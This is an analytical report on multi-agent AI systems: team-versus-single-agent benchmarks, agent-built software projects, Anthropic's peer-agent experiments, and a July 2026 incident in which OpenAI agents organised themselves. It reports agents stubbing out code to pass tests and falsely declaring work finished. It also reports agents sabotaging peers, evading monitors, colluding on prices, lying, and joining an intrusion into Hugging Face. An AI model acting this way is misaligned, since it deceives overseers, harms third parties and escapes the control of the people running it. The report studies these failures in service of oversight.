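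| Model | Verina, one agent | Verina, team | Clever, one agent | Clever, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

The single agent could make 16 attempts of up to 32 rounds each, or 512 rounds in all. The team could start 128 subagents with 8 rounds each, or 1,024 rounds. The losses with GPT-5 and the two Claude models are more convincing because those teams did worse despite the higher limit. Gemini's gains of 2.1 and 1.4 points could come from the higher limit, although its team also did better when Gloeckle and colleagues plotted success against computing. It isn't clear why Gemini differs. The task and the team were the same for all four models, so a developer can't tell from the task alone whether splitting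 it will help.

On Clever, a single GPT-5 agent that had not succeeded after 22 model calls did better to start again than to continue, while a team did better to continue up to about 1,200 calls. In another test, people divided a version of Heapsort, a well-known sorting algorithm, into three routines and specified what each should do. Claude Opus 4.5 eventually proved it correct using 357 subagents. Gloeckle and colleagues regard their evidence from sorting algorithms as anecdotal, but it suggests that a team can keep making progress on one attempt for much longer than a single agent can.

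### From short answers to long tasks

For questions with short answers, most of what a team gains over a single quick attempt comes from extra computing. A single agent that reasons for longer, or a vote over independent answers, usually does about as well as a team using the same number of tokens. The evidence doesn't rule out some benefit from coordination, and a mixture-of-agents may score a few points higher with models that can't reason at length.

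Long tasks in a changing environment differ from these tests. Tran and Kiela left out tools, so their agents had only the question and what the model already knew. When subagents search the web or run programs, each brings back facts the others have not seen. The data processing inequality then implies an advantage only for a single agent that has read everything they read. Voting also becomes less useful as a low-compute alternative to a team, because it can't undo actions the copies have already taken.

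The context also grows with the task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate when it becomes worth handing work to a fresh agent. Their example is a ledger with one transaction per step. Each transaction adds *k* tokens to a single agent's context, and every token adds *λ* to its chance of an error at each later step. (Strictly, *λ* measures the change in the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which is almost the same when errors are rare.) A chain of fresh agents avoids this build-up, but each handover adds a risk *h* and a summary of *s* tokens. If every agent handles one transaction, the chain does better when the number of steps *L* satisfies

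*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

With *k* = 400, *s* = 300, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02, the right-hand side is 21.5, so the chain does better than the single agent from 22 transactions onwards. The single agent's loss from a long context grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the chain's loss from handovers grows linearly. If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, *λ* is zero and the chain never does better, which is the case Tran and Kiela's theorem describes.

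Those values are only illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured the actual values for one model on a real ledger task. From these measurements, they predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would begin to outperform a single agent at ten steps. The chain did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they did not test shorter ledgers, where they expected the single agent to do better. They note that a single agent could get the same benefit by clearing its context between parts of a task, which is consistent with the results of Cai and colleagues.

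In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) compared a team with a single agent on longer tasks, using equal numbers of output tokens. They trained a model to act as a coordinator and up to eight specialists that share files and a message board. Across 12 tests, a single agent that kept thinking until it had used as many tokens as the team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. Eight independent agents, with a selector choosing among their answers, also reached similar scores. The team was about three times as fast as the single agent and almost twice as fast as the independent agents.

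These times are calculated rather than measured. The team's gains were largest on office and research work that divides easily, and using a team didn't help on programming tests. The training also seems to matter, because when Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation, each scored lower on 12 of 16 tests than it did alone.

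## Large software projects built by many agents

Whole software projects are some of the longest tasks that teams of agents have taken on. A program of 100,000 lines, at roughly ten tokens a line, comes to about a million tokens, enough to fill an agent's context before it does any work. In 2026, developers at Anthropic, Cursor, Bun and GitHub used agents to write four programs of that size or larger.

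### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's account of an experiment in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language, intended to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent had instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. Whenever a session ended, a script started another with an empty context.

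The team had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. The agents shared their code through Git, a program that tracks and combines changes. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

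Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who has worked on several widely used compilers and languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

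The agents' compiler is not a replacement for an ordinary compiler. The programs it produces are less efficient than those from GCC, a long-established free compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors allows only 32 kilobytes of code, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so the build still uses GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

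### Why Cursor's locks failed

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave its agents a less clearly defined project: writing a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. It also describes hundreds of agents working at once. Lin later told Willison that the peak was about 2,000, while Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, reports that most runs peaked at several hundred. These figures are compatible if the week-long run was unusually large.

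Cursor's first team of agents had no hierarchy. Every agent checked one shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and updated the file. To stop agents from overwriting each other's entries, the harness required them to lock the file first. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others edited the file without locking it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

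A single lock shared by all the agents limits how many tasks a group can finish, whatever its size. If each task takes an hour and the agent holds the lock for 20 minutes of it, the group can't finish more than three tasks an hour. Carlini's locks avoided this because each covered one task instead of the whole list, so an agent that found a task taken could start on another straight away.

Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also kept making small, safe changes and avoiding the difficult parts, because none of them was responsible for the browser as a whole.

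### Planners that write no code

Cursor needed several more attempts to find an arrangement that worked. It first had one agent write a plan, a second assign the tasks to workers, and a judge decide after each round whether to continue. No round could end until the slowest worker finished, and the plan could not change when new problems appeared. Cursor next combined planning and assigning in one agent, which also had to research, review, edit and merge. That agent stopped workers for no apparent reason, did their work itself and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

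In the final design, a main planner is responsible for the whole browser but writes no code. It can hand part of the browser to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers, and then reports to the planner that assigned the task. The report covers the work and any doubts or unexpected findings, so the planner can revise its plan.

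This arrangement addresses both faults of the flat group. Workers don't have to take turns with a shared file, and every difficult part of the browser has a planner that keeps setting tasks for it. The planner's context also fills with plans and reports instead of code, which makes it easier to keep track of the overall aim. But Cursor changed its models and instructions along with the organisation, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from having planners. Flat groups can also work. A flat group built Carlini's compiler, and up to 80 Claude agents have worked as peers on a text game.

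Cursor also gained speed by removing checks. It removed an agent that inspected every change before merging, because that agent had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin also found that requiring error-free code at every step brought the project almost to a halt, since one typo could lead many agents to try to fix the same error. Without that rule, the system peaked at about 1,000 sets of changes an hour. The number of errors stayed small and steady, but the code needed a final round of repairs before any release.

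Reorganising the agents could not fix the problems caused by their written instructions. Agents instructed to implement web standards spent time on features that hardly any site uses. They also relied on third-party libraries for parts they could have written themselves, until the instructions for a later run listed libraries they must not use. An early version had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin describes the eventual result as almost entirely runnable, and Cursor never meant outsiders to use it.

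### Two ports of existing programs

Two later projects were ports, in which a program is rewritten in another language but should behave as before. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was about 535,000 lines of Zig code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents moved it to the language Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the port, so the account is not independent.

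Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. Within about two minutes they were using Git commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, with 16 in each, so about 64 ran at once.

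However, far fewer than 64 agents were writing new code. When repairing compiler errors, they worked in groups of four, in which one agent wrote a repair, two reviewed it and one applied the reviewers' corrections. Sumner gave each reviewer only the changed lines, without the writer's reasoning, and told it to assume the changes were wrong. One reviewer found that the new code would release the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors.

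The port cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. During the 11 days, Sumner mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand. Before accepting the port, Sumner read much of it alongside the original and checked that the tests were really running.

GitHub rebuilt the harness behind its Copilot coding agent more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the move from TypeScript to Rust took about three and a half months and produced over 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub, who led the work, estimated spending about $120,000 on tokens and three weeks on the project. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

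GitHub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions throughout. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that colleagues reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the new harness to other programs, but that nobody read all 800,000 lines.

It is unclear how many agents GitHub ran at once, but it may not have needed many. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program). That is about nine a week, averaging 6,250 lines of finished code each. At ten tokens a line, the average request would take up about 62,500 tokens, which fits easily in one agent's context.

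### Tests as a means of coordination

A test runs part of a program and compares the result with the correct one. Agents can use tests to check their work when no person is available, which is why Carlini spent more effort on the tests and the agents' environment than on anything else. Tests can also reduce the need for a coordinator. If 500 tests fail for unrelated reasons, each failure is a separate task. Agents can take these tasks in any order and rerun the tests to see what the others have finished, without exchanging messages.

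In the Bun port, the list at first contained about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness sorted by file and divided among the 64 agents. Later it contained failing tests. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Bun's continuous integration system runs these tests automatically whenever new code is uploaded. Two days after the first run on that system, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

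In Carlini's compiler project, using many agents stopped helping when they ran out of separate tasks. After the compiler passed nearly all its tests, each agent could still try to compile a different small program. But compiling Linux was one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes, so they did no better than a single agent.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the selected files were fine, and if it didn't, the test could narrow down the fault by switching some of them back to GCC. Ten rounds of halving are enough to find a single faulty file among 1,000. With this test, each agent could look for a different bug in different files. Carlini had to add another method to find pairs of files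 that worked separately but failed together.

The agents also needed tests with short output and short run times. Carlini kept the output to a few lines, because thousands of lines would have filled the agents' contexts. Agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1 or 10 per cent of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could notice when something that used to work had broken. The samples differed between agents so that the team still covered everything.

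If work is divided by tests, agents may pass a test without doing the job. When Sumner told agents to make the Rust code compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Tests also miss faults in behavior they don't cover. Bun's tests make over a million individual checks, yet the port introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. One came from a command that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside the command, but Rust runs it in debug builds, which developers use to look for faults, and skips it in release builds, which are meant for users. The fault therefore appeared only in release builds.

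Ports suit this way of working because the old program already defines the correct behaviour, although Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody has written down. For the compiler, established test suites and GCC defined the correct behaviour. Cursor's agents had to rely more on written instructions to build the browser, which may explain why vague wording did so much harm in that project.

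### Whether one agent could have done it

| Project | Agents at once | Time | Lines | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 100,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's browser | hundreds, perhaps 2,000 | about a week | over 1 million | trillions of tokens |
| Bun | about 64 | 11 days | about 780,000 | about $165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot | unclear | 14.5 weeks | over 800,000 | about $120,000 |

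None of these projects included a proper single-agent run for comparison. The closest was Lin's first attempt at the browser, in which one Claude Opus 4.5 agent wrote a plan and Lin repeatedly told it to "keep going". The agent lost track of its work and kept declaring success too early. But the later teams used newer models and a much better harness, so this failure is weak evidence of what one agent could have done with both. Cursor got as far as a simple browser without JavaScript before it built its large teams, and Lin's reason for building them was that one agent would have been far too slow.

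To compare the team that built the compiler fairly with a single agent, an experimenter would give one Opus 4.6 agent the same prompt, tests and GCC reference, and the same 2.14 billion tokens. The agent would work through about 2,000 sessions in sequence, starting each with an empty context and reading the notes from the previous one. The experimenter would then test both compilers on programs that neither the team nor the single agent had seen. The experimenter would also need to repeat both runs, because one good or bad design decision in the first few days can affect everything built on it.

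A single agent could take up to 32 weeks to do what 16 agents did in two. The same calculation gives nearly two years for Bun. The actual time would probably be shorter, because a single agent has no conflicting changes to merge and does not duplicate repairs, but saving calendar time is still the clearest benefit of using a team. This was particularly important for Bun, because Sumner expected a year-long port to hold up all other work on the program. GitHub avoided that problem without working as fast, by replacing its components one by one. The time saved is not proportional to the number of agents, as Cursor found when twenty agents shared one lock.

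The size of these projects doesn't by itself show that they needed a team. Carlini's agents read 2 billion tokens, more than any single context could hold, but in every session the agent started from nothing and learned about the project from its files and notes. A single agent working through the same number of sessions would have had just as much context in total. On ProgramBench, one agent working five times in a row gained about as much as five agents working at once.

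There is even less evidence that the teams produced better software than one agent would have with the same amount of computing. Carlini had given earlier models the same project, and Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler, but it could not handle large programs. Moving to Opus 4.6 changed that, but using 16 agents did not overcome the remaining limitations. Bun's reviewers did catch real mistakes, probably in part because they had not seen the writer's reasoning. But a writer and a reviewer could have taken turns, so this supports using a second agent but does not justify using 64.

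## Claude agents placed together as peers

The 16 agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler had no coordinator, but they shared one goal and a large set of tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents often shared less. Anthropic finds that agents work well together when one can use another as a tool, sending it a clear request and getting a result back. They do much worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

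### 266 flaws against 21

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code, the method it uses in its own scans of open-source software.

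These results are from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. The figures for core code are estimates because Anthropic reports only that roughly half of the group's flaws were outside core code.

| | Group with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code | about 133 | 21 |
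| Core flaws per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but the two searches did not cover the same code. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in each project's core directories, while the group could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find.

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in the core code alone. The group's estimated rate there is still about 50% higher, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, too few to measure their rate precisely. With different luck, they might have found anywhere from 13 to 32, or 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. The group's rate in the core is probably an underestimate, because its 27 million tokens include those it spent elsewhere. Most of the group's threefold advantage came from where it looked, and the rest is too uncertain to credit to cooperation.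 The forum may also have helped the group choose where to look, since the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To test this, Anthropic would have to let independent agents search everywhere too.

The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but only 12 turned up in both searches. Anthropic concludes that the methods largely complement each other, though the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, compared with 9 the other way around.

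The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both searches missed. The group found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57 per cent. If its 133 core flaws are also 57 per cent of the total, the core code contains about 233 flaws, and neither search found about 90 of them. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. When so many flaws remain, two searches will overlap little even if they work in much the same way, so an overlap of only 12 is weak evidence that cooperating agents find different kinds of flaw.

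Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, also reads the result as showing similar numbers of flaws per token. Anderson expects cooperation to matter more in a real attack. An agent working alone can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker often must combine several flaws and benefits from getting more done before the defenders respond.

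### A game written by up to 80 agents

An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't disrupt the others' work, but a mistake in a software project can, because each part has to fit the rest. To test this kind of work, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. The agents again had their own machines and a forum, and they also shared a code repository.

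All the games were bad. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, and their interfaces were nearly incomprehensible. Anthropic compared how the groups had worked by measuring the share of pull requests that the agents merged into the main program, and code sharing, which is how much an agent works in the same files as others.

Suppose an agent wrote a share *w* of a file. The code sharing for that file is 1 − *w*, the part other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average over its files in which each file counts in proportion to *w*:

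code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1, or 0.18. A plain average would give 0.5, so the weighting makes it harder for an agent to look collaborative because of a small edit to another agent's file. But an agent that only corrected spelling in other agents' files would still score close to 1.

In groups of 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share merged fell steeply as groups of these models grew. A group of 80 agents has about 70 times as many pairs whose work could conflict as a group of 10.

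Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent stayed in files it had written almost entirely itself. This is a sensible way to avoid overwriting other agents' work, and human programmers do it too, but it doesn't ensure that the files fit together. One agent can write combat rules in which a player has 100 points of health while another writes healing potions for a player who has 10. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes and also shared files to any great extent. Every game was poor, so the experiment can't show which habit leads to better software.

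Anthropic also varied the instructions. Some groups were told only to form teams and cooperate, some received a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and some had a chief executive agent whose assignments the others had to accept. None of these variations made much difference, although planners had helped Cursor's agents build a browser. One possible reason is that Cursor's harness enforced the division of work, whereas the chief executive had little means of enforcing its assignments. The game also lacked the tests that had guided the compiler project, and it is hard to write a test for whether a game is fun.

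### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic set no subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents in this group could have shared what they learned, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

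Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, their harness and their context. When all three are the same, every copy has the same most probable output. A model's output is partly random, but if one branch name has a probability of 60 per cent, about 18 agents in 30 will use it. Thirty human programmers would each draw on different work experience when choosing a name.

When agents tend to make the same mistakes, the group fails differently even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain mistake. On average three of them will make it, whether or not their mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least half the group makes one is less than one in ten million. If all 30 always act alike, the chance is one in ten. Someone who has prepared for only three failures at a time would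 then face 30 in an average of one run in ten.

In a test with job queues, the agents shared a system that could handle only limited traffic. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Asking more often is a reasonable way for one agent to catch the next free slot, but when all the agents do it, none of them gains an advantage and the requests clog the system.

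Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on common rules, but notes that this depends on the model and its instructions. Communication didn't help agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. They settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

In a pricing game, Claude agents coordinated their prices instead of undercutting each other. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Buyers go to the cheapest seller. If four sellers charge 15 and share 100 buyers equally, each earns 125, but a seller who drops to 14.99 takes all the buyers and earns 499. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private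 channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public list.

It is unclear how much of this collusion happens because the agents are copies, since very different sellers can also follow each other's posted prices. Training also matters. Anderson reports that Claude lied and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, and that this behaviour disappeared after Anthropic omitted certain business training and training against hostile agents from Opus 4.8.

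Because copies of the same model can fail together, Anderson concludes that a different model should monitor the agents, preferably one from a different model family.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Members of a group can also have different information, as the five agents did in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with four candidates. Psychologists call a group problem a "hidden profile" if the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer but combining the unshared facts reveals the right one.

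*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to take people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. From these shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, which together rule out West City. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck, which together rule out East Town. North Hill can still be reached by a driveway, so it is the right choice, but no agent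 could have worked that out alone.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model completed 400 episodes. A majority voted for the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36 per cent with other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

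The lower scores are no better than guessing. If four voters each toss a coin, the right option gets at least three votes in 31 per cent of episodes. If all four follow the same coin toss, it does so in 50 per cent. Anthropic writes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but the figures look more like a jump by one model than a steady rise.

Probability explains some of the difficulty. Suppose each of the four agents has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. A fact all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time, but a fact only one agent knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. The four unshared facts about the bridge and the tunnel will all come up in the same discussion less than 1 per cent of the time. The shared facts then seem better supported, because several agents repeat them.

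People also have trouble pooling information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on information they all share than on what only one member knows. On three of the problems that Li and colleagues used, 60 per cent of people chose correctly when they had all the facts, but only 39 per cent did after a discussion when the facts were divided among them. GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped much further, from 73 to 23 per cent.

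Li and colleagues also tested 15 models on a set of 65 such problems. Groups averaged 30.1 per cent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent. Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the problems to find out whether the groups failed to share the facts or failed to use them.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
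| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| A fixed exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts went into its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them. In the fixed exchange, each agent spent two rounds offering one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the best evidence and voted. An ordinary instruction to share everything worked less well, and GPT-4.1 reached 47 per cent with it on the three original problems. Having the harness disclose the facts is therefore safer than relying on the agents to do it.

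Full disclosure is practical here because each agent has only a few sentences to share. When agents have too much material to pass on in full, the fixed exchange is more useful, though each agent must still recognise which of its facts might matter to the others.

### When to believe a single source

A group that learns to give more weight to a lone dissenter becomes easier to deceive. Anthropic examined this risk in another test, where one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. The agent got its information from four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic did not warn the agent that any source might be unreliable.

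The overlap made the lies detectable, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the agent with two programs, one that believed every scout and one that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second program. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

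An instruction to distrust any claim that only one source reports would help in this test but do harm in the hidden-profile test, where each decisive fact comes from only one source. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more or less trusting in general can't solve both problems. People rely on institutions to tell the cases apart. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness, and a trader who lies loses customers. An agent in one of these groups has no reputation to lose, and the others won't remember it afterwards.

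### Three agents and three languages

The groups described so far had either a common task or separate tasks that did not conflict. Anthropic also tested a group with conflicting instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one model each had to translate the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, into a different language. They worked in Claude Code for four hours and started with no information about one another.

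An agent that installed a Rust version would later find that a TypeScript version had replaced it, and would restore the Rust one. Agents of every model soon treated such changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

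Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way. The rest never settled. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

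The 98 per cent figure understates how forcefully Mythos 5 acted, because in some runs an agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. On a machine that real customers depended on, the lockout might already have caused damage by then. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating, and that they can take forceful action faster.

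A truce can also be a poor outcome for the people who gave the instructions. In many runs the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a person to step in, which is what an overseer would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs they held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and the other two gave up their assignments after losing. The agents had decided among themselves which of three conflicting instructions to carry out, and because no person approved that decision before it took effect, it was at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

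### Peers outside the experiments

The language test measures what agents do once they have incompatible instructions, but not how often that happens in practice. It is probably uncommon so far, since the companies Reid and colleagues consulted hardly ever connected agents by design, but it can happen by accident. Anthropic monitors most of its internal use of its models, and its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes one such case, which it classes as very rare.

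A faulty harness started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder, where they were supposed to solve mathematics problems. They shared files and a limit on how often they could call a service. Many of them killed the other agents' processes and tried to protect their own with disguised names or decoys. Some avoided certain words in their reasoning because they mistakenly thought a keyword filter was shutting them down.

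The same model almost always reached a truce in the language test. The mathematics agents had compatible instructions, but they shared a folder and had a wrong explanation for what was happening to them. A model's good record in one kind of conflict is therefore limited evidence of how it will behave in another. Giving each agent its own folder would have prevented much of the trouble with any model, although agents can still compete for a shared limit on calls.

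Most groups in deployment will also be less uniform than Anthropic's, because their agents will have different contexts and often different models. That should make identical mistakes less common, but agents can still mistake agreement for evidence. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents using models from several companies work on shared goals for eight hours a day. In one game, some agents were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was one, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the time-stamped message, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt the record. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

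False claims can also grow as agents pass them on. The Village agents offered a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. They recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the project they were telling people that the charity was using it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Kozobarich presents the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment, so these cases can't show how common such failures are or whether a single agent would have avoided them.

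Training agents to get along may make them less likely to fight but more likely to collude, a risk Anderson warns of in agents that readily defer to one another. Real agents have already cooperated without permission, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

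## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a security test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared place to write, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published two accounts, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

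### A test that was partly impossible

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside it.

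About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Some had budgets large enough to work for days, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the group.

The agents could all download software from one internal service. One agent, which had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, decided that the task was impossible. It noticed that other agents used the same service and left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents had started with separate tasks, but they were now leaving work and instructions for one another, so an overseer had a single system to watch.

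### A coordinator with a tenth of the assignments

About ten hours after the first note, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that this agent could take over the research, so it sent the new agent a file of notes. The new agent became the group's main coordinator. It objected to duplicated effort, divided the work into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. The others were not obliged to do as it asked, and its influence came from its budget and the notes.

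Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. The figures are rough because they combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

The successor influenced more agents than its share suggests, because the agents it chose often delegated work in turn. If a coordinator assigns work to five agents and each of them passes work to five more, 30 agents are working as a result of the coordinator's five messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that led back to the successor. For a group of 1,200, that result is consistent with a total of about 180 to 590 agents.

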